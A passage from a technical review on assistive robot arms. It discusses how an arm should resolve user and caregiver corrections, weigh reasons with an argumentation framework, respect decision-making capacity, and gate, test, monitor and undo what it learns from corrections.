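The closest evidence from people who use robot arms is Styler and colleagues' study of wheelchair users' preferences. It compared control by the user with control by the software, so it doesn't show how much say those users would give a caregiver.

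A household robot can also put one person's preferences first when someone else interrupts. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects when a second person tries to command the robot during a task. The robot can ignore that person, pause to talk to them, switch to their request, or tell its main user and wait for instructions. Before using the robot, the main user responds to 20 sample conflicts, five from each of four categories, and rates how urgent each one is. A language model uses these answers to choose the robot's response.

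In Li and colleagues' preliminary test, the more accurate version identified 77% of conflicts and correctly recognised 95% of normal situations. These figures cover other conflicts too, such as a person blocking the sink, and the paper does not report whether users agreed with the chosen responses. A robot that misses nearly a quarter of conflicts should not rely on detection alone to protect the user's choices. The sample questions would still be useful during installation, when the user has time to consider them.

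Letting the user decide everything can be unfair to the caregiver. If the spoon stops at 12 cm, the caregiver has to deal with the spills. The user's authority over their own body does not give them unlimited authority over the caregiver's work.

### The caregiver

Stegner and Mutlu's study most clearly supports giving caregivers authority. The researchers interviewed five of the seven caregivers who took part. All but one of those who discussed commanding the robot thought it should follow a hierarchy. One suggested that a nurse manager should program the robot's priorities while caregivers dealt with needs as they arose. Based on these interviews, Stegner and Mutlu recommend that a robot check residents' requests with a caregiver before acting on them. For example, if a resident with diabetes asks for sweets, the robot would say it needs to ask first.

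A caregiver may know about a diet or a swallowing problem that the robot can't detect. But the interviews took place at one facility with people who had never worked with a robot, and the researchers did not interview residents. A general rule of checking with a caregiver first would also work poorly there. The researchers saw residents left waiting when calls from others interrupted their caregivers, so a user who needed approval to adjust the spoon could have to eat uncomfortably until someone was free.

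Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, monitoring, and companionship*, argue that caregivers' interests matter in their own right and sometimes take precedence. They draw on the same focus groups as Bedaf and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In one scenario, a 75-year-old man gambled online with his robot's help and stopped it from reporting his falls. Some older participants thought his family had a legitimate interest in his debts, because his children would have to deal with the consequences. Some professional carers suspected that the children might only be protecting their inheritance.

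Jenkins and Draper also warn that if relatives can program the robot, domineering ones could use it to control the person it serves. Preventing all customisation would avoid this, but would also stop the robot from adapting to the user. They recommend that everyone agree the terms of use before the robot arrives. Bedaf and colleagues' older participants likewise thought cooperating with the robot was reasonable if the user had agreed to its role in advance.

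### The owner

Opinions about who should control a robot also depend on who owns it. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative that received 325 responses. The think tank asked whether a robot should fetch alcohol for a woman whose doctor had told her to stop drinking, and junk food for a severely obese man who had had a stroke.

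In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half said so when someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey a patient who owned it changed their answer to "never" when the patient was not the owner. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

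Robohub does not explain how the initiative found its respondents, so the percentages may not represent the public. They still show that many people care about ownership without being sure that they should. Ownership would be a poor way to decide whose corrections an assistive arm follows. If the owner decided, an insurer or clinic that paid for the arm could choose how close a spoon comes to the user's mouth, while a user with the same disability who could afford to buy the arm would choose for themselves.

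### Dividing authority by subject or person

Many decisions about an arm clearly belong to one person. Stegner and colleagues propose giving residents and caregivers different permissions. Residents could edit tasks that involve them, while caregivers could see all tasks and block some edits that would endanger a resident's health. Their example is a resident who tries to cancel a medication delivery. If a caregiver blocks the cancellation, the medicine still comes to the room, but whether the resident has to take it is a separate decision.

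Most of Jenkins and Draper's participants who discussed a relative's plan to take away a man's walking sticks thought the family should consult a doctor or other professional first. Some also thought his sons had more right to intervene than his daughters-in-law, even though the women did much of the caring. A designer who based the robot's permissions on common opinion alone would therefore also build in assumptions about family rank.

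Dividing authority by subject is difficult because one setting can belong to several subjects. The spoon's distance from the user affects the user's comfort, how much laundry the caregiver has to do, and possibly the risk of choking. If the caregiver can label any disagreement a safety matter, the division doesn't protect the user. A clinician should decide in advance which settings are medical, explain why, and set a date to review the decision.

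Separate profiles for the user and the caregiver avoid some disputes. When wiping the table, for example, the arm can move at the preferred speed of whoever is using it. But the spoon's distance from the user's mouth should stay in the user's profile, whoever gives the command. If the robot loaded the caregiver's profile whenever a caregiver started a meal, the user's comfort would depend on who was on shift.

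### Decision-making capacity and support

The exception that carers made for cognitive impairment needs a narrower test than a diagnosis. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice doesn't by itself show otherwise. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A person meets it if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate a choice by any means. Slow answers through a joystick or straw don't count against them. Someone who can't manage their bank account may still be able to decide where a spoon should stop.

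The Act also requires others to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and requires states to give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. In 2015 Texas became the first US state to legally recognise supported decision-making agreements. In these agreements, a disabled person chooses someone to help them understand and communicate decisions while keeping the final say.

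A robot arm can provide some of this support by showing the user both distances with an empty spoon, letting them try each one, and asking again when they are less tired. Someone the user trusts can explain the choice, but the robot should record the user's answer separately from that person's opinion.

The robot shouldn't assess a user's capacity to make decisions, because it could mistake a spasm, a slow interface or an unusual preference for confusion. If a qualified person finds that the user can't make a particular decision even with support, the arm needs a record of which decision that is, who may make it, and when someone will reassess the user's capacity to make it. This finding doesn't give a caregiver control over the rest of the arm's behaviour.

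A user's corrections still matter after the user is found to lack mental capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests, which includes considering their past and present wishes. A user who repeatedly pushes the spoon away is expressing a present wish, even if they cannot explain it. The robot should give way to these pushes and log them for whoever makes the decision.

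### Holding the change and asking both people

Jenkins and Draper hope that people can settle most disagreements through compromise and negotiation. One response to the Open Roboethics poll similarly suggested that the patient and doctor program the robot together. The robot can allow time for this by postponing the disputed change and asking both people about it.

The robot should ask the user first, without showing them the caregiver's answer. A user who depends on the caregiver for washing and dressing may find it hard to disagree with them face to face. The caregiver can reply on a phone after the meal. The robot should ask each of them for a preferred distance, an acceptable range and a reason, because the range and the reason may reveal a solution.

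Putting the change on hold can also favour one side, because a caregiver who set the current distance can keep it by never answering. During the dispute, the robot should therefore use the distance the user last confirmed, if it is within the protected constraints. If the user has never confirmed one, the robot can follow their corrections at each meal without learning from them.

Asking both people takes effort from them, so they should agree in advance on how to settle conflicts likely to recur. During installation, they could decide who chooses the spoon's distance, what the caregiver may change when the user is ill, and which disputes go to a clinician. They should review this agreement regularly, because the user may come to find the original terms oppressive.

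### Weighing reasons with MUP-QBAF

If people explain their corrections, software can compare their reasons. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called MUP-QBAF, short for Multi-User Preferences Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework. It represents each option and each reason as an argument with a numerical score, and arguments can support or attack one another.

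The method first checks whether people really disagree. Each person marks every option as wanted, rejected or neither. Civit and colleagues define three types of conflict:

- One person wants an option that another rejects.
- Two people want different options.
- Two people reject different options.

The spoon dispute fits all three. If the user wanted 12 cm and the caregiver didn't mind, there would be no conflict, and the robot could choose 12 cm without asking further questions.

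Every argument starts with a base score τ between 0 and 1. The options get equal base scores, so that neither has an advantage at the start. Reasons can come from people or from the robot's observations. For each argument, the software adds the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get E. The final strength is

τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) when E is above 0

τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) when E is 0 or below

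In the spoon example, both options start at 0.5. The caregiver's reason, that the soup spills, has a score of 0.6. It supports 6 cm and attacks 12 cm. The user's reason, that they need time to prepare to swallow, has a score of 0.8 and does the opposite. For the 6 cm option,

E = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

strength = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.04/1.04 = 0.48

For the 12 cm option, E is +0.2 and the strength is 0.52, so the robot chooses 12 cm.

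Now suppose the robot has observed the user coughing when the spoon stops close to their mouth. The designer treats the coughing as a safety risk with a score of 0.9, which supports the 12 cm option and attacks the 6 cm option. E for the 6 cm option becomes 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.9 = −1.1, so its strength falls to 0.23, and the strength of the 12 cm option rises to 0.77.

If two options tie, the method uses a backup rule that the designer chooses. Civit and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the people for more information or choose the more efficient option. In a tie over feeding, the robot should ask, because choosing by efficiency could favour the caregiver's wish for a quicker, tidier meal.

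### The frailty-test case

Civit and colleagues applied the method to a robot that guides older people through balance and walking tests for frailty. If a test goes wrong, the patient and caregiver may disagree about repeating it. In one example, the caregiver has two reasons to repeat it and the patient has one reason not to, a shortage of time. All the scores are 0.5, so the decision is to repeat the test, by 0.6 to 0.4. The patient then loses their balance. This strengthens a separate argument about the risk of falling, from 0.5 to 0.6, and the decision changes to not repeating, by 0.505 to 0.495.

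The researchers then calculated the result for every combination of active reasons, with all the base scores at 0.5.

| Disagreement | Repeat the test | Do not repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient wants to repeat, the caregiver does not | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| The caregiver wants to repeat, the patient does not | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| The same as the second row, without the fall-risk arguments | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

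These percentages count every combination equally, however rarely it would occur in practice. They show how strongly the fall-risk arguments affect the decision, including when the patient wants to try again. The decision would almost always go against a patient who understands and accepts the risk.

Healthcare professionals and care recipients helped supply the arguments in design sessions. The evaluation consisted of calculations, and nobody used the method to settle a real disagreement. Civit and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs testing in the real world and over longer periods. They also left for later work the software that would turn what people say into arguments and explain the robot's decision to them.

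### Who sets the scores

In the spoon example, each reason supports one option and attacks the other by the same amount, and both options start at 0.5. The option with the higher total score therefore always wins, so whoever sets the scores decides the outcome, and the formula determines only the margin.

| Caregiver's reasons | User's reason | Strength of 6 cm | Strength of 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
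| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the caregiver wins by adding a second reason, such as saving time. Someone who can speak easily can give five reasons while a person who selects them with a straw is still choosing one. The robot could limit the number of reasons on each side or combine similar ones, but a designer would have to decide which reasons are similar.

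If the user and the caregiver score their own reasons, both can choose 1, and the scores no longer distinguish between those reasons. If a clinician sets the scores, health may count for more than comfort. Civit and colleagues note that caregivers' medical reasons might deserve higher scores, but warn that this could favour caregivers at the expense of the care recipient's autonomy. They also suggest a future safeguard against people who manipulate the result.

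The scores for observations need the same scrutiny. The user might have coughed because the spoon was too close, or because they had to lean forward to reach it. If the designer had assigned the risk of 0.9 to the 12 cm option instead, the caregiver's choice would have won, 0.66 to 0.34.

A reason's effect also depends on how people connect it. In Civit and colleagues' analysis of one case with all the reasons active, reasons linked directly to an option changed its strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while those that only supported or attacked another reason changed it by about 0.01. If the software records "I choked last year" as support for the user's need for time, that statement could count for far less than if it were linked directly to an option.

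For these reasons, the method is better suited to organising a discussion than to deciding what happens to someone's body. The robot can show both people the reasons it has recorded and ask whether any are missing or wrong. It should at least hold off on the change when the result is close. If both options start at 0.5, a strength gap of less than 0.1 means the two sides' totals differ by less than a third of a point.

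### An order of rules for the arm

No single rule works for every correction, but an arm can apply several in a fixed order:

1. Anyone may stop the arm at any time. Stopping it does not change a preference.
2. During a motion, the user's latest command takes priority over a caregiver's, within the protected constraints.
3. A lasting change to how the arm approaches or touches the user needs the user's confirmation, whoever made the correction.
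4. The caregiver decides settings that affect only their own work with the arm, such as its speed when they use it to wipe the table.
5. If a setting affects both people, the robot holds the change and asks both. If they still disagree, the user decides what happens to their own body, and a clinician advises on any medical risk.
6. If the user can't make a particular decision even with support, the person with legal authority for that decision makes it and takes the user's corrections into account.

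No study has tested this order. The user has the final say over the spoon, but the caregiver's reason can still change the result. Once the robot has recorded that the user needs time and the caregiver wants fewer spills, it can suggest a motion that neither push demonstrated. For example, the spoon could wait at 12 cm until the user signals that they are ready, then move slowly to a closer distance that the user has approved.

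## Testing the gate and watching it in use

The rules for limits, confidence, unclear corrections and conflicts need a fixed order, so that the same correction always leads to the same decision. While someone is correcting the arm, it gives way within the protected constraints. When they let go, the software takes each change it might learn through these steps:

1. If the change would loosen a protected constraint, the robot refuses it and tells the user why.
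2. If the robot can't identify who made the correction, it holds it.
3. The robot tests whether its features explain the correction, one feature at a time. If none does, it holds the correction when a combination of features could explain it. Otherwise it stores the correction as unexplained and offers to learn a new feature after the third similar one.
4. If the meaning is still uncertain, the robot learns, refuses or asks, whichever has the lowest expected cost.
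5. If the change affects how the arm approaches or touches the user, or goes against a setting that another person confirmed, the robot holds it until the right person answers.
6. The robot plans with the new weights, checks the plan against the protected constraints again, saves the old weights and adopts the new ones.

The table shows how the procedure handles three corrections. In the second, the user finds the cup too low after the last change. On three consecutive days, the user pushes it up with a force of 4 newtons and sideways with 1 newton. The 0.9 probability that height explains this push is illustrative, like the earlier probabilities.

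| Step | User pushes for more speed near the mouth, already at the limit | User pushes the cup up for the third time | Caregiver pushes the spoon from 12 cm to 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits | Over the limit | Within limits | Within limits |
| 2. Source | Not reached | User | Caregiver, from their tag |
| 3. Features | Not reached | β is 1 for height and 0.06 for distance | Spoon distance explains it |
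| 4. Meaning | Not reached | 97% likely to be a change of mind | Clear |
| 5. People | Not reached | No conflict | The user confirmed 12 cm |
| Result | Refuse | Height weight falls from 0.95 to 0.41 | Ask the user, then the caregiver |

The check on protected constraints comes first because no later step could reverse its result. A well-aimed push for more speed has a high β, and the user might confirm it, but the arm still must not exceed the speed limit. Checking the limit first saves the user from answering a question by sip-and-puff about a change the robot would refuse anyway. It also keeps the limit independent of β, which is only an estimate. Step 6 repeats the check on the path planned with the new weights.

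Any step can stop the robot from learning from a correction, even if the correction passes all the others. For example, the caregiver's push passes the confidence test, but the robot still has to ask. If a caregiver's push is unclear and may also conflict with the user's wishes, the robot should first find out what the push means, because the conflict may then disappear.

This rule makes wrong refusals more common. If steps 2 to 5 each independently stopped 5% of good corrections, the whole procedure would stop about 19% of them. Engineers therefore need to test the whole procedure as well as each step.

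### Testing with corrections whose intent is known

To count the gate's errors, a tester must know what each correction was meant to do. A technician can collect corrections whose purpose is known in the same way as the calibration data, and should also include touches that aren't corrections, such as a hand resting on the arm.

These corrections must be different from the ones used for calibration. *Learning to Compose* (2026) applies the same principle to robot software updates, where results used in deciding whether to accept an update cannot also serve as an independent audit of it.

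The two error rates have different denominators:

wrong acceptance rate = corrections wrongly learned / corrections the robot should have refused

wrong refusal rate = corrections wrongly refused / corrections the robot should have learned

The tester should count holds separately, because each one may require the user to answer a question. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between the types of error. For example, if one test correction in ten should be refused, a gate that accepts everything is 90% accurate without refusing any of them.

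Counting only wrong acceptances is just as misleading. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a safety filter for simulated robot arms. The filter removed 98 to 100% of safety violations on five of six tasks, mostly by replacing the robot's commands with zeros, and the robot completed none of the tasks. Without the filter, the robot had succeeded on only one task, at a rate of 2%, but the violation count alone would have made the filter look excellent. A gate that refuses every correction would likewise make no wrong acceptances.

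The tester also needs a separate rate for each user. If a gate wrongly refuses 2% of good corrections from nine users and 80% from a tenth, the average is under 10%, but the arm barely learns from the tenth user.

### A trial in which nothing is learned

Before the gate controls any learning, it can run for a trial period in which the robot records each of the gate's decisions but keeps its weights fixed. The arm still yields to each correction during the current motion. In the evening, the user reviews a few of the day's corrections and explains what they meant by each one. The sample must include some corrections that the gate would have accepted, because only those can reveal a wrong acceptance.

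The trial also shows how many questions the robot would have asked. If that is too many, such as six a day, the designer can change the settings before the user has to answer them.

No published study appears to have run such a trial on an assistive arm. Because the arm doesn't learn during the trial, the user may make the same correction at every drink, so the sample is less varied than in normal use. The trial also can't show how people react to a change the arm has learned. It should therefore be short, perhaps two weeks. After that, the robot could first let changes last only until the end of the current motion, then make lasting changes only with confirmation, and finally follow the normal procedure.

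### How many corrections a test needs

If the gate wrongly accepts a fraction p of the corrections it should refuse, the chance of no wrong acceptances in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, after a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives this formula and the results for 20 and 50 trials. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, note that 300 independent runs without an incident support an upper bound of about 1% on the incident rate. The last column of the table assumes that a user makes three corrections a day and that the robot should refuse one in five of them.

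| Corrections the robot should refuse, with none accepted | Highest plausible rate of wrong acceptance | Time for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 33 days |
| 50 | 5.8% | 83 days |
| 100 | 3.0% | 167 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 days |

One wrong acceptance would raise the number of trials needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to about 470, so no reasonable study with a single user can establish a low rate of wrong acceptances.

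Pooling corrections from many users adds less evidence than the number of corrections suggests. Yang and colleagues warn that extra trials within one correlated session add little evidence, and corrections from one person are correlated too. Suppose 30 users supply ten corrections each, and the correlation between errors from the same user is 0.2. The standard adjustment for clustered data divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.2, leaving the equivalent of about 107 independent trials and a bound of 2.8%. Even a good pooled rate is little evidence of how well the gate will work for a user whose movements are unlike everyone else's.

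At a rate of 1%, the gate would wrongly accept about two corrections a year from the user in the table. That is tolerable for corrections to the height of a cup, but not for corrections to the limit on its speed near the face.

The technician can discover a serious problem with wrong refusals much sooner, in one or two sessions. If the gate refuses 16 of 20 good corrections from one user, the true rate of wrong refusals for that user is between about 56% and 94%, with 95% confidence.

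Graded scores can also reduce the number of trials a designer needs to find out which of two gate settings suits a user better. The designer can measure how far a weight moves in the wrong direction under each setting, instead of recording only whether it did. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents sequential tests for comparing robots on such scores, which let the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that a test of this kind reduced trials on real robots by about 45%. In one comparison, 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. Stopping early requires a test designed for it, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test makes a false result more likely.

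### Robots whose policy has no named features

Many newer robots have no list of features. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Engineers can fine-tune it on interventions, in which a person takes over and shows the robot what to do. Without feature totals to compare, such a robot can't calculate wasted effort or β, so the gate has to evaluate the proposed update instead of the correction.

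Some systems adopt updates without a test of this kind. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that learns while it works. A person takes over when necessary and confirms which attempts succeeded. The software trains only on those attempts, using both the person's actions and the robot's own. It produces a new version of the policy after every five successful attempts, and the robot switches to it before the next attempt. The method improved performance on four tasks, each in under an hour. However, Gu and colleagues describe no acceptance test for new versions and did not check whether the robot kept its skills over the long term.

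A successful attempt is not proof that the intervention was a good one. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses real interventions and finds that they are often suboptimal and can diverge from what the robot is learning. Its method relies on human guidance early on and returns to the original task reward as people intervene less. This works when the reward measures what matters, but an assistive arm's reward for delivering a cup would not reflect whether the cup passed too close to the user's chest.

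Learning from corrections can also damage skills that nobody corrected. *RECALL* (2026) reports that success on old tasks collapsed when a model was trained only on new recovery data. When the training also included old data, the model succeeded in 95.6% of trials on the tasks it was meant to retain.

### Testing an update before keeping it

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on humanoid robots that continue to learn after deployment. It proposes putting each update through a series of checks, starting with those that need the fewest resources. The software limits the size of the change, tries it in simulation, confirms that no safety-critical skill has worsened, and checks that the robot's goals still match what people want. Throughout, a person can pause learning or restore an earlier version. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system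 that enforces the check on safety-critical skills.

For the cup arm, a similar procedure could work as follows:

1. The software trains a candidate from a saved version, using the new corrections together with old data.
2. It rejects the candidate if its motions differ much more from the old ones than the corrections called for.
3. It runs the candidate in simulation on old tasks and on safety cases, such as the user's head moving towards the cup.
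4. It measures the candidate's motions from outside. After the sideways push with the accidental dip, the cup should pass farther from the chest but stay within, say, 2 cm of its old height.
5. The user watches the arm make the new motion with an empty cup and can reject it.
6. The arm uses the candidate for a set number of drinks, with the old version ready to take over. The robot then keeps the candidate or restores the old version.

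Step 4 recovers part of what named features provide, because engineers can measure height and distance even if the policy has no separate weight for either. It can't detect a change in a property that nobody thought to measure.

The simulation should include the filter that enforces the protected constraints. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intervention-Robust VLA* that a filter can push a robot into situations its training barely covered, where it performs badly. In their experiments, training on more varied demonstrations raised the rate of safe success from 0% to as much as 90%.

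Engineers should set the pass marks before they see the candidate's results, and the learning software must not be able to change them. *RegenHarness* (2026) includes both requirements in its rules for updating a robot's software. These requirements extend the one-way rule for safety limits to the gate.

The best evidence for testing candidates comes from *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The robot tries each candidate for up to 25 attempts at its normal tasks, falling back on the old policy or scripted motions when necessary. It keeps a candidate only if the skills that candidate was trained for improve and neither overall success nor success at earlier skills falls by more than ten percentage points.

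| Method, on ten simulated tasks | Success on new test cases |
|---|---|
| Never updating the policy | 64.8% |
| Updating on a fixed schedule, with no test | 65.8% |
| Updating when useful, and testing each candidate | 73.8% |

The robot rejected five of 12 candidate updates. Some of the improvement may come from better timing, because the last method also chose when to train. On a real robot, success on one task rose from 35% to 70% after an accepted update. On another task, the robot rejected the update and success stayed at 40%.

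An assistive arm would need stricter rules than these. The robot checked an earlier skill only if the candidate had used it at least five times, so a rarely used safety behaviour could get worse unnoticed. It also compared each candidate with the version then in use, so several accepted updates could each lose a few points and together lose far more than ten. Comparing every candidate with the version the technician originally approved would prevent this.

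Qin and colleagues tested a gate by deliberately damaging 12 candidates in simulation. The gate rejected all 12, which was almost certain because the damage was well above its threshold. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates, though the rate ranged from 0 to 50% across runs. They separately tested a monitor that restored the old version when performance fell by more than 15%. It caught nine of the damaged versions, and the three it missed were all in the same run. Since the monitor reacts only after the robot has used a bad version, it works better as a backup than as a replacement for the gate.

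A gate can also be too strict to be useful. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a synthetic pushing task in which a conservative gate accepted no updates and a less strict one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, the robot learned better by adopting every update than by using either gate. Caution matters more for an assistive arm, because its user may not be able to correct a bad update.

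Keeping the original policy frozen makes an update easier to reverse. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) adds a small correction module to a frozen policy. When the module is off, the robot behaves as it did before. Human corrections determine when the module acts and in which directions it may move the arm, and a task reward determines the movement. Across three tasks with 12 trials each, success rose from 33% to 75%. A version that directly copied the human corrections succeeded in 31% of trials. An assistive arm could keep one such module for each user, but it would need a reward that measures comfort.

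Very little of this work involved disabled people at home. Qin and colleagues used only simulations. Zhang, Gu, Singh and their colleagues used real robots, but for tasks such as stacking cups and packing a chain into a box. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), care providers for older adults taught two JACO arms over three visits to a research home. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people with paralysis gave their preferences after watching videos in which a human operator controlled a robot's arm. The home study in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* tested how a user controlled the robot and did not cover learning from corrections.

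### Signs that the gate is failing

Once the arm is in daily use, nobody knows the intent behind most corrections, but the robot can still monitor for patterns that suggest a problem.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps making the same correction | A missing feature, or a wrong refusal | Offer to learn the feature, and check β for each push |
| The user soon reverses what the robot learned | A wrong acceptance, or an update that went too far | Restore the old value and ask what the user meant |
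| The robot refuses nearly everything from one user | Settings that don't fit the user's tremor, strength or interface | Recalibrate with that user |
| The robot accepts nearly everything from one user | Pushes too weak to refuse, or a one-axis control | Require confirmation for lasting changes |
| The user ignores questions | Too many questions, a bad time or an interface out of reach | Ask less often and check the interface |
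| A setting drifts slowly towards a limit | Small errors that add up, or one person repeatedly overriding another | Stop learning that setting and review its history |
| Corrections stop | A well-adjusted arm, or a user who has given up | Ask the user |

The last sign is easy to misread because an arm that nobody corrects looks successful in the log. A technician should ask whether the user is satisfied and check how often they still use the arm.

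A count of refusals can trigger an alert, for example when the robot refuses four or more corrections in a group of ten. If it normally refuses 10% of a user's corrections, the chance of that many refusals is about 1.3%. At three corrections a day, checking each new group of ten would cause between one and two false alarms a year, which a technician could easily handle.

To detect drift, the robot should compare each setting with the value the user last confirmed. Suppose a scaled update adds 0.015 to the height weight at each of three drinks a day, and the alert threshold is 0.1. The weight rises by 0.045 a day, so comparing it with the previous day's value never triggers the alert, but comparing it with the last confirmed value triggers it on the third day, when the total change reaches 0.135.

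### The log, the undo function and who reviews them

Each entry in the log should record the correction, who made it, the path at the time, the result of each step, and the settings before and after. A technician can then find which rule caused a bad decision. Nguyen and colleagues note that there is still no agreed way to audit a change that a robot has made to itself.

*RoboLineage* (2026) is a useful example for a robot that updates a whole policy. Its software links each version of the policy to its parent version, training data and test results. It then recommends using the new version, holding it back, restoring an old one or collecting more data, and a person decides.

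The user should be able to undo a change with one command through their normal interface. The gate must not evaluate this command, because it could then block the user from undoing a change it had wrongly accepted. The robot should confirm what it has undone and let the user restore it, in case the command was accidental.

With named features, the robot can undo one change and keep the later ones. If the user regrets the update that lowered the height weight from 0.95 to 0.41, the robot adds 0.54 back and leaves the other weights unchanged. If the robot learns by retraining a neural network, it can't subtract a single correction, so it has to restore an earlier version or train again without that correction.

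An undo must never restore an old safety limit. If a technician lowered the speed limit on Tuesday and the user returns to Monday's settings, the robot should bring back Monday's preferences but keep Tuesday's limit. The robot must also check the restored path, since the wheelchair or table may have moved. An undo cannot reverse a spill or an injury, so the arm still needs the checks that come before learning.

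The user should review the log first, in a short weekly summary such as "I now carry the cup higher. Keep this or change it back?" A technician should check the error patterns and gate settings every day or two at first, then monthly, and again whenever the user's health, wheelchair or interface changes. A clinician should review refused requests to relax a limit. The manufacturer can combine records from many users to look for errors too rare to notice in a single household.

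The log also contains private information, including when the user eats, how their movement is changing and when they disagree with a caregiver. The user should decide who can see it, and a caregiver should not automatically see the user's answers about their care.
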